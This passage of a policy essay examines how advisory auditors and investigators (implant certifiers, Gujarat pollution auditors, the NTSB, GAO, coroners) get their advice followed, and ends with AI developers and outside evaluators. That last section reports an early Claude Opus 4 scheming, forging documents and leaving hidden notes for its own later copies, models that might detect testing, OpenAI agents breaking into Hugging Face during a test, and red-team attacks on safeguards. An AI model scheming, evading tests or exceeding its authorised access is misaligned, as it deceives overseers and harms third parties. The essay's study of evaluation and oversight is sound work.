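Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In February 2020, in a health insurer's case, the court accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts. French courts went further. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in a case covering about 2,700 women.

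Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be careful, and potential damages on this scale far exceed the fees from one manufacturer. But the Paris judgment came 11 years after inspectors discovered the fraud, and by then many of the managers who made the decisions had presumably moved on. Patients also have to prove that the certifier was negligent, which is difficult when the manufacturer deliberately deceived the certifier.

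The 2017 Regulation deals with some of these weaknesses more directly. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and make a surprise visit at least once every five years. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must tell a new one about earlier refusals. Under these rules, PIP would have faced at least two surprise visits during its years with TÜV Rheinland, which might well have exposed the industrial silicone. However, the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

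### Changing who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat that tested what happens when a company loses control over its auditor. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories, and involved the same pollution regulator as the inspection study in the previous section.

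Since 1996 a court order had required such plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution, recommended improvements and reported to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that auditing a textile plant actually cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

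The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" typically took place about ten days after the audit.
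- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end, the researchers also carried out back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

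| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Readings actually within the limit six months after the last audits | 57% | About 60% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

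Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest, and many remained over the limit.

These plants were the most likely to face severe penalties if their audit reports were honest. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than one and a half times over the limit, the figure was below 10%. Accurate audit reports made the regulator's existing penalties more threatening, although the reports were not binding by themselves.

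The size of the reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also very high, but the larger figure still deserves some caution. They tentatively estimated the benefits at about $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

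The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported much more pollution once accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part mattered. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still help them win clients unless they were assigned at random. Copying only the cheapest part would probably produce a weaker result.

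The approach also depends on findings that someone else can check. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get a comparable number. It is much harder to check a judgment that a company's risk management is adequate. Medical device certification involves both kinds of finding, so back-checks would suit tests of the silicone in an implant better than reviews of a quality manual.

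India's national government has since adopted random assignment of registered auditors to projects in the Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and give the agency that registers auditors a general duty to monitor their performance. Whether India gets results like Gujarat's will probably depend on those details, because a plant can still put pressure on an auditor who has to collect the fee from it.

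If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that this leaves private audits "purely advisory" and gives companies little reason to invest in them. This overstates the problem, since the Gujarat audits were also advisory and still reduced pollution. A greater danger is that an official could clear a plant that an honest auditor had found to be polluting. Requiring the official to take new measurements before overruling the auditor would make this harder.

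## What happens to safety recommendations without legal force

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has issued recommendations for nearly sixty years but has no power to make a regulator or a manufacturer act on them. Recipients have still carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

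Advice without legal force therefore works quite often. But the average gives a new line in a maintenance manual the same weight as a braking system for a national rail network, and expensive recommendations can go unimplemented for decades while people die in accidents that those measures could have prevented.

### How the NTSB follows up

When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law gives the Secretary 90 days to reply in writing, according to GovInfo's text of the statute. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. The reply must also include a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses, according to OpenJurist's copy of the section, *49 USC 1135*. An internal department order, DOT (2026), shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

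This is a comply-or-explain duty much like the one the Digital Services Act places on large platforms, but the section doesn't extend it to manufacturers or airlines. The NTSB can only ask them to respond, as it does in the first tip in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

The NTSB labels every recommendation and updates the label as replies come in. "Open—acceptable response" means that the recipient has a suitable plan but hasn't finished. "Open—unacceptable response" means that the recipient disagrees or, under definitions the NTSB published earlier, is taking too long. According to its *Status Explanation*, the NTSB closes a completed recommendation as "acceptable action", or "acceptable alternate action" if the recipient met the objective in another way. It can also close a recommendation as "unacceptable action", which in practice means that it has given up. The NTSB's closed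 recommendations therefore include outright refusals, unlike an auditor's closed findings.

A recommendation usually takes several years to close, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, even when the work is simple. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard, because a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controls its pitch. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company told mechanics to replace the ring every time they take the mechanism apart, warned operators about unapproved seals, and rewrote the assembly instructions. The NTSB closed all three recommendations in April 2026.

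### What the 82% leaves out

The success rate covers only closed recommendations, so a refusal doesn't lower it until the NTSB stops pursuing the recommendation and closes it. The table uses the NTSB's figures for federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard in 2025.

| Agency | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
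| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Others | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

In 2025, the NTSB closed five recommendations to the highway agency, which regulates car safety, and accepted the agency's action on all five, giving it a 100% success rate. Another 62 recommendations were still open with agency responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable. The rate counts only closed recommendations, so an agency's record looks better while the NTSB keeps these open and continues trying to persuade it.

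The FAA's record is weaker. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, a joint project with student journalists at Indiana University, examined NTSB recommendations issued since 2000. Nearly 25% of those to the FAA had ended with an unacceptable response, or the NTSB had replaced them with a new recommendation after another crash.

The rate also gives every recommendation equal weight. De Havilland's lock ring, seals and instructions count as three successes, while a recommendation to equip tens of thousands of miles of railway counts as one. An agency could reach 82% by completing only paperwork, without any engineering changes. The easy items still matter, since the lock ring might have saved ten people.

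Partial fixes are harder to count. In 2012 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to follow the shipping industry's rules when testing civilian staff for drugs and alcohol after accidents. The Coast Guard introduced drug tests but not alcohol tests, and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as fulfilled. The NTSB closed it in 2025 but rated the Coast Guard's response unacceptable, though a more generous grader could have called it an acceptable alternative.

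No outsider checks these grades, and the NTSB has an interest in showing that recipients follow its advice. The Coast Guard case suggests that the NTSB doesn't grade leniently, at least when it is writing for Congress. It may sometimes be too strict, since it is also judging alternatives to its own recommendations. The totals are uncertain too, since its annual report lists 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures for 2025, while its website lists 67 and 9. The share of acceptable closures is about 90% in both.

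A cumulative rate also changes too slowly to reveal a recent decline. The NTSB was already reporting "almost 82 percent" when it had issued about 12,100 recommendations, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*. Its 113 acceptable closures in 2025 were well below the 2021–2025 average of 188 a year. The NTSB says the number fluctuates for various reasons, and one low year doesn't establish a trend.

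### Six years of reasons

In March 2018 a helicopter on a sightseeing flight came down in New York's East River, and its five passengers drowned. The operator had classified the flight as aerial photography, which came under lighter rules than ordinary passenger flights. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" narrowly, give its inspectors guidance on flights that use such exceptions, and put all air tours under one set of national standards.

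The FAA replied that its flexible reading of "aerial work" let it cover many activities. That is a reasonable argument against a fixed definition, which operators might learn to get around, but it has little bearing on national standards for air tours, which the FAA refused for the same reason. The FAA also pointed to a 2024 rule that requires more operators to have a safety management system. The NTSB answered that such a system can't replace common standards. In 2025 the NTSB closed all three recommendations and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable, because the FAA had made clear it would do nothing more.

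The FAA had met its duty to explain, but as with X's refusals under the Digital Services Act, nobody had the job of deciding whether the explanation was good enough.

Some refusals involved very little money, so cost can't explain them. The NTSB had also asked the FAA to remind its inspectors of existing guidance on airlines going through mergers, bankruptcies or high staff turnover. The FAA declined to send a new bulletin and pointed to one it had sent to staff before the recommendation, which did not emphasise that guidance.

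### Trains that stop themselves

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the NTSB recommended that regulators study automatic control of trains. The modern version, positive train control, uses satellite positioning, radio and trackside equipment to compare a train's position and speed with what the signals and speed limits allow. If the driver doesn't slow down in time, the system applies the brakes.

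The NTSB put train control on its first list of "most wanted" improvements in 1990 and kept it there for years. Railways installed versions of it on a few routes, but because of the cost, the Federal Railroad Administration didn't require it nationally. When the agency wrote a rule in 2010, it estimated that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as the accidents it would prevent. A regulator that has to justify its rules by comparing costs and benefits could hardly have adopted this one voluntarily.

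On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Congress then passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 16 October. The Act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines carrying passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

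The railways missed the deadline. They had to design equipment that worked on one another's tracks, find radio frequencies and get permission for thousands of antennas. As the date approached, several warned that they would stop running trains rather than break the law. Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two further years for railways that met certain conditions. The system would have slowed two Amtrak trains that took curves too fast. The first entered a curve in Philadelphia in May 2015 at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the limit, and eight people died. The second crash, at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killed three.

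In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that positive train control was working on all 57,536 miles of track that the law covered. By the NTSB's count, the system could have prevented more than 150 accidents since 1969, in which more than 300 people died.

Thirty-eight years of advice had produced a few equipped routes, and the law completed the installation in twelve. This comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect, because satellite positioning and digital radio became cheap and reliable in the meantime. In 1970, nobody could have built the system across a whole network, even under a legal order. By 2008, though, railways had been able to install it for years, and the statute set a deadline and penalties, which the NTSB could not do. The advice was also useful, because it gave Congress a detailed proposal when the Chatsworth collision prompted it to act. Without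 one, legislators would have had five weeks to devise it.

### Aircraft that cannot see each other

Since 2020, the FAA has required aircraft in busy American airspace to carry ADS-B Out, a device that broadcasts their position. But it has never required ADS-B In, a companion receiver that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB had been recommending such systems for decades, according to AP's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026).

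On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position, but an ADS-B In receiver could still have helped, because ground stations can relay the radar position of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. NTSB simulations indicated that ADS-B In could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

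The receiver would have been a last defence. The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to a helicopter route that ran too close to aircraft using one of the runways. It made two urgent recommendations about the route in March 2025, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. They covered one small area, the department could act alone, and 67 people had just died. Requiring receivers, by contrast, meant imposing costs on airlines, private pilots and the armed forces nationwide.

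In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required the receivers in certain airspace. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under its fast-track procedure. The Pentagon had endorsed the bill in December but withdrew its support days before the vote, citing cost and security, as CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reported. In April the House passed its own ALERT Act by 396 to 10.

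The House and Senate bills differed over how precisely Congress should specify the remedy. Sam Graves, a Republican leader on the issue in the House, argued against tying aviation to a single technology, according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*. He also objected that the Senate bill dealt with only one of the NTSB's main recommendations. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reported that the House bill required certain aircraft to carry collision-mitigation technology by 31 December 2031 and allowed portable receivers as an alternative. Victims' families replied that some of the technology the bill relied on was not ready for sale, so companies would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to delay. The history of positive train control gives them good reason to worry. The NTSB first thought the House bill inadequate but supported it after amendments.

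In July 2026, six months after the NTSB finished its investigation and issued 50 recommendations, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in an NTSB statement that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", though she credited Congress with important steps. In November, House and Senate negotiators agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft, but they had no bill text yet and no agreement on military aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported that the military provisions were still unsettled in early December.

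Nearly two years after the collision, Congress had still not made carrying the receivers a requirement. The defence act of December 2025 did include a clause on military helicopter flights around Washington, but it allowed waivers, and Homendy opposed it as a setback for safety. After Chatsworth, Congress had legislated within five weeks. The railways had no powerful ally inside the government, whereas the Pentagon's change of position probably cost the ROTOR Act the one vote it fell short by.

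### How the Government Accountability Office gets compliance

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose recommendations are also advisory, has measured its success more strictly than the NTSB does. For many years it calculated the share of each year's recommendations that agencies had implemented four years later, counting any still open as failures. The share was roughly three quarters in a typical recent year.

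The 77% for 2025 can't be compared directly with these older figures, because GAO now allows a fifth year for implementation. GAO used to justify the four-year limit by saying that agencies were unlikely to implement a recommendation after that. If so, the extra year should make little difference, but GAO made the measure easier to meet just as it was missing its target, which is reason for some suspicion.

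Agencies comply partly because GAO keeps following up on its recommendations. It sends the head of each major agency a yearly letter listing the open recommendations it considers most important, and since 1990 it has published a list of government programmes at high risk of waste or failure. Its officials also testify before Congress, and a 2019 law requires agencies to report on their open recommendations when they request funding.

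GAO also has the advantage of often recommending that an agency manage its own affairs better, for instance by writing a plan or keeping better data. The NTSB often asks a regulator to impose costs on an industry that will resist. GAO's pressure might therefore achieve much less with the NTSB's recommendations, even though the two success rates look similar.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

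A British coroner has far less opportunity to follow up. On 3 July 2009 a fire spread through Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of flats in south London, and killed three women and three children. After the inquests ended in March 2013, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the government, the local council and the London Fire Brigade. The rule she wrote under required them only to reply within 56 days, and her role ended with the inquests.

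Kirkham found that Approved Document B, the official guidance on fire safety in building design, was difficult to use. She asked the government to make it clearer, particularly on how fire spreads over the outside of a building. She also asked the government to publish national guidance on when residents should stay in their flats during a fire, and to encourage landlords to fit sprinklers in existing towers.

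Eric Pickles, the minister responsible, replied in May 2013, within the deadline. He expected a new edition of the guidance in 2016 or 2017 and added that fire protection was a complex subject which should remain partly a matter for professionals. Over the following years, a group of members of Parliament repeatedly wrote to ministers asking them to hurry. The new edition had not appeared by 14 June 2017, when a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in west London reached the plastic-cored cladding and spread over the outside of the building, killing 72 people.

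The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found that the department had not treated Kirkham's recommendation on the guidance with any urgency. By 2016 officials knew of the danger from combustible cladding and had failed to act. The government's campaign to cut regulation had so dominated the department that matters affecting the safety of life were "ignored, delayed or disregarded".

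Workers fitted Grenfell's cladding in 2015 and 2016, so a new edition of the guidance within a year or so of Kirkham's letter would have given the designers, the contractors and the council's building inspectors a chance to reconsider the cladding. That might not have saved the tower. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products burned, and that the firms refurbishing Grenfell had paid too little attention to fire safety, so some of these companies might have ignored clearer guidance too.

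The London Fire Brigade failed in a different way. Kirkham had asked it to improve how commanders manage large fires and how control-room staff handle calls from trapped residents. The brigade accepted much of this and changed its policies, but at Grenfell its control-room staff ran into many of the same problems, and the inquiry concluded that it had not learned the lessons of Lakanal House. A public record that simply marked these recommendations "accepted" would not have shown this failure, which only someone testing the control room could have found.

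Moore-Bick recommended a legal duty on the government to keep a public record of recommendations from coroners, public inquiries and parliamentary committees, with the steps it has taken on each. The government would also have to record its reasons for rejecting any recommendation and report to Parliament every year. In February 2025 it promised an online record of public inquiries' recommendations. The record would have to include coroners' recommendations as well to cover a case like Lakanal House, where the recommendations came from a coroner.

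### Should investigators be able to give orders?

Moore-Bick could have proposed making some recommendations binding, but he left the decision to the government and asked Parliament to monitor it. There are good reasons not to give investigators the power to issue orders.

An investigator with regulatory powers would have to investigate its own decisions. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because accidents may expose failures in the department's own work. After the Boeing door-plug accident, the NTSB blamed the company's training and oversight of its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing cause. If the NTSB had approved Boeing's procedures after an earlier accident, it would have had a reason to look less closely at them.

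Binding powers would also make people more guarded. The NTSB lets airlines, manufacturers and unions lend technical experts to its investigations, because they often know the equipment best. Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A manufacturer that expected an order at the end of the investigation would send lawyers with its engineers. Investigators who depend entirely on voluntary access, as most AI evaluators do, would risk losing even more cooperation.

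An advisory body can recommend measures that the law doesn't yet require and a regulator can't justify. If the NTSB could have ordered positive train control, it would have had to defend the cost of the system in court, and would probably have asked for something smaller. But some of an advisory body's recommendations will be wrong or too expensive, and a regulator should be free to refuse those.

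These reasons for denying the NTSB the power to give orders don't justify leaving 197 recommendations open indefinitely while federal agencies and the NTSB disagree about them. The FAA could be right about some of its 60, but neither it nor the NTSB can settle the argument, and Congress usually steps in only after a disaster. In 2024 Congress required the NTSB to report on recommendations it made to the transport department and the Coast Guard and then closed as unacceptable, summarizing the recipient's response and its own reasoning. That requirement covered seven recommendations for 2025, but it doesn't apply to the 197 that are still open, where a regulator could still change its mind.

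## How AI developers respond to evaluators who cannot compel them

When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law at least entitles the board to a reasoned answer. People who evaluate AI models usually have no such right. The developer decides whether to give evaluators access, what to show them and what to do about their advice, and evaluators have often needed its approval before publishing their reports.

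The published cases come only from developers that invited outside evaluators in and allowed publication of the results, so nobody can use them to calculate how often developers in general follow evaluators' advice.

### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. A company can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so before the release OpenAI retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as a malicious user might, to be as capable as possible at hacking and at dangerous biology and chemistry. It then checked whether the retrained model reached the "High" danger level in OpenAI's own safety policy.

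OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including the Californian nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), to criticise its method. According to METR (2025), OpenAI gave them a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a rehearsal on another model, and its researchers answered questions. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned testing for catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether to release the model.

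METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One of the six was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model had already beaten experts on the three other biology tests, so ProtocolQA could have decided the danger rating. OpenAI switched to a corrected version, because the old one had overstated what models could do, and retested all the models.

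By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other eleven. OpenAI counted nine in total, one more than METR. The difference may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considered only partly addressed.

OpenAI accepted five of the six recommendations in full, and these improved its tests. The sixth asked for clear criteria for the "High" level, which would have let outsiders judge whether the model had reached it. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't show them to METR.

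METR confirmed the changes by reading OpenAI's published paper and did not repeat the experiments. In an appendix to the model card, the technical document that accompanied the release, OpenAI also listed which recommendations it had implemented and which it had not. It gave METR its reasons for not adopting the rest. No law required OpenAI to do this, though the Digital Services Act requires something similar of large platforms.

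### Advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had received blunter advice three months earlier. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside Anthropic. Apollo had tested that version before the model's release in May 2025. In contrived scenarios that gave the model a strong goal, it schemed far more than earlier models had. For example, it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself.

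Anthropic published Apollo's objection to an early version of the model in its own system card. It explained that this version had been too willing to obey harmful instructions and that further training had reduced the problem. Anthropic released a later version, so strictly speaking it never sold the one Apollo had objected to.

But no outsider confirmed the repair. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had repeated Apollo's assessment on the final model, and relied on its own related tests instead. A product certifier would have had to verify such an important repair itself. Apollo had already done the assessment once, so repeating it would probably have cost little compared with training the model.

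### Flaws found by government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and kept testing it after release. CAISI found two new security flaws, which it at first thought nobody could exploit. It then combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

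The UK institute looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it internal policy documents and versions of the models with some protections removed. The institute sent more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI made changes in response, including retraining a model. They met weekly, so the institute was well placed to retry an attack after a fix. However, OpenAI wrote the published account of the results.

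In 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter after Amazon, one of its main investors, found a weakness in a model's safeguards. Anthropic claimed that the filter blocked the technique for exploiting the weakness in more than 99% of cases, Graham Turner of the technology site DIGIT reported.

Developers have good reason to accept findings like these. An attacker could use the flaw against their customers, and fixing it doesn't delay a product for long. Testers also don't need to persuade anyone that a working attack is a problem.

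### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Judgments about overall risk leave more room for argument. Since 2025 Anthropic has argued in published reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2025) reviewed the first, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work or safety measures.

For the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages it withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would expose a model that could tell it was being tested, and recommended studying that problem further.

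Anthropic answered some objections privately. It had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but that people had given those a basic check. METR then downgraded an objection from significant to minor. The downgrade was reasonable, but Anthropic's report didn't include the explanation, so readers had to rely on METR's account. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as well.

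METR found more serious problems in another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

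Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report other signs of progress, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power.

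METR (2026) considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because METR's own tests and months of public use had shown no sign of such abilities. That judgment was fair, but it gave Anthropic little reason to hurry. METR published its review in May, too late to affect the model's release in February.

METR published two versions of this review. One covered the report as it stood in April, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct its sentence about the survey. In the second version, METR dropped its objection to that sentence because Anthropic had promised a correction, which had not yet appeared. A later report could show whether Anthropic also changed the survey, which would be a more significant response than correcting the sentence.

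In November 2026 METR published a larger study of Anthropic, after spending 11 weeks with its internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

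Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a better reason than there is for most redactions, but McCandlish conceded that these redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The study also touched on a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The threshold is in the company's frontier AI framework, which states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra can say so in public, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold applies. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands.

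### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigate. It first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

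The agents had produced far more material than the three investigators could read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the results often missed key details or were wrong. The investigation was still valuable because outsiders rarely see inside an incident like this, but it was much shorter than the six weeks the FAA spent at Boeing and its supplier.

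In October, METR drew on the incident when it proposed how such assessments should work. It asked for a broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's models, including internal incidents, and for access close to what an employee studying the same questions would have. The following month, OpenAI adopted part of this proposal by letting METR examine one large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than what METR had outlined.

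### Promises made in September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, quickly promised the same. Unlike evaluators who see only the finished model a few weeks before release, embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and ask the people who built it what went wrong.

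On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent board committee would receive the reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems.

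On paper this settles who oversees the repairs, which many audit laws leave open. But the accord is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, and sets no penalty for companies that break it. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could hire a lenient auditor, read the report in committee and change nothing, and the public might never know.

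Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies later agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration. They are to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for a first review by the board committee by the end of that month. A company that misses these dates faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

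### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture seems to fall short of that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

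On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators start on much weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

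OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table sets them beside METR's position at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; models and questions agreed in advance; conversations only with approved staff |
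| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run; a study of OpenAI's monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of tests for misbehaviour after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

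Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

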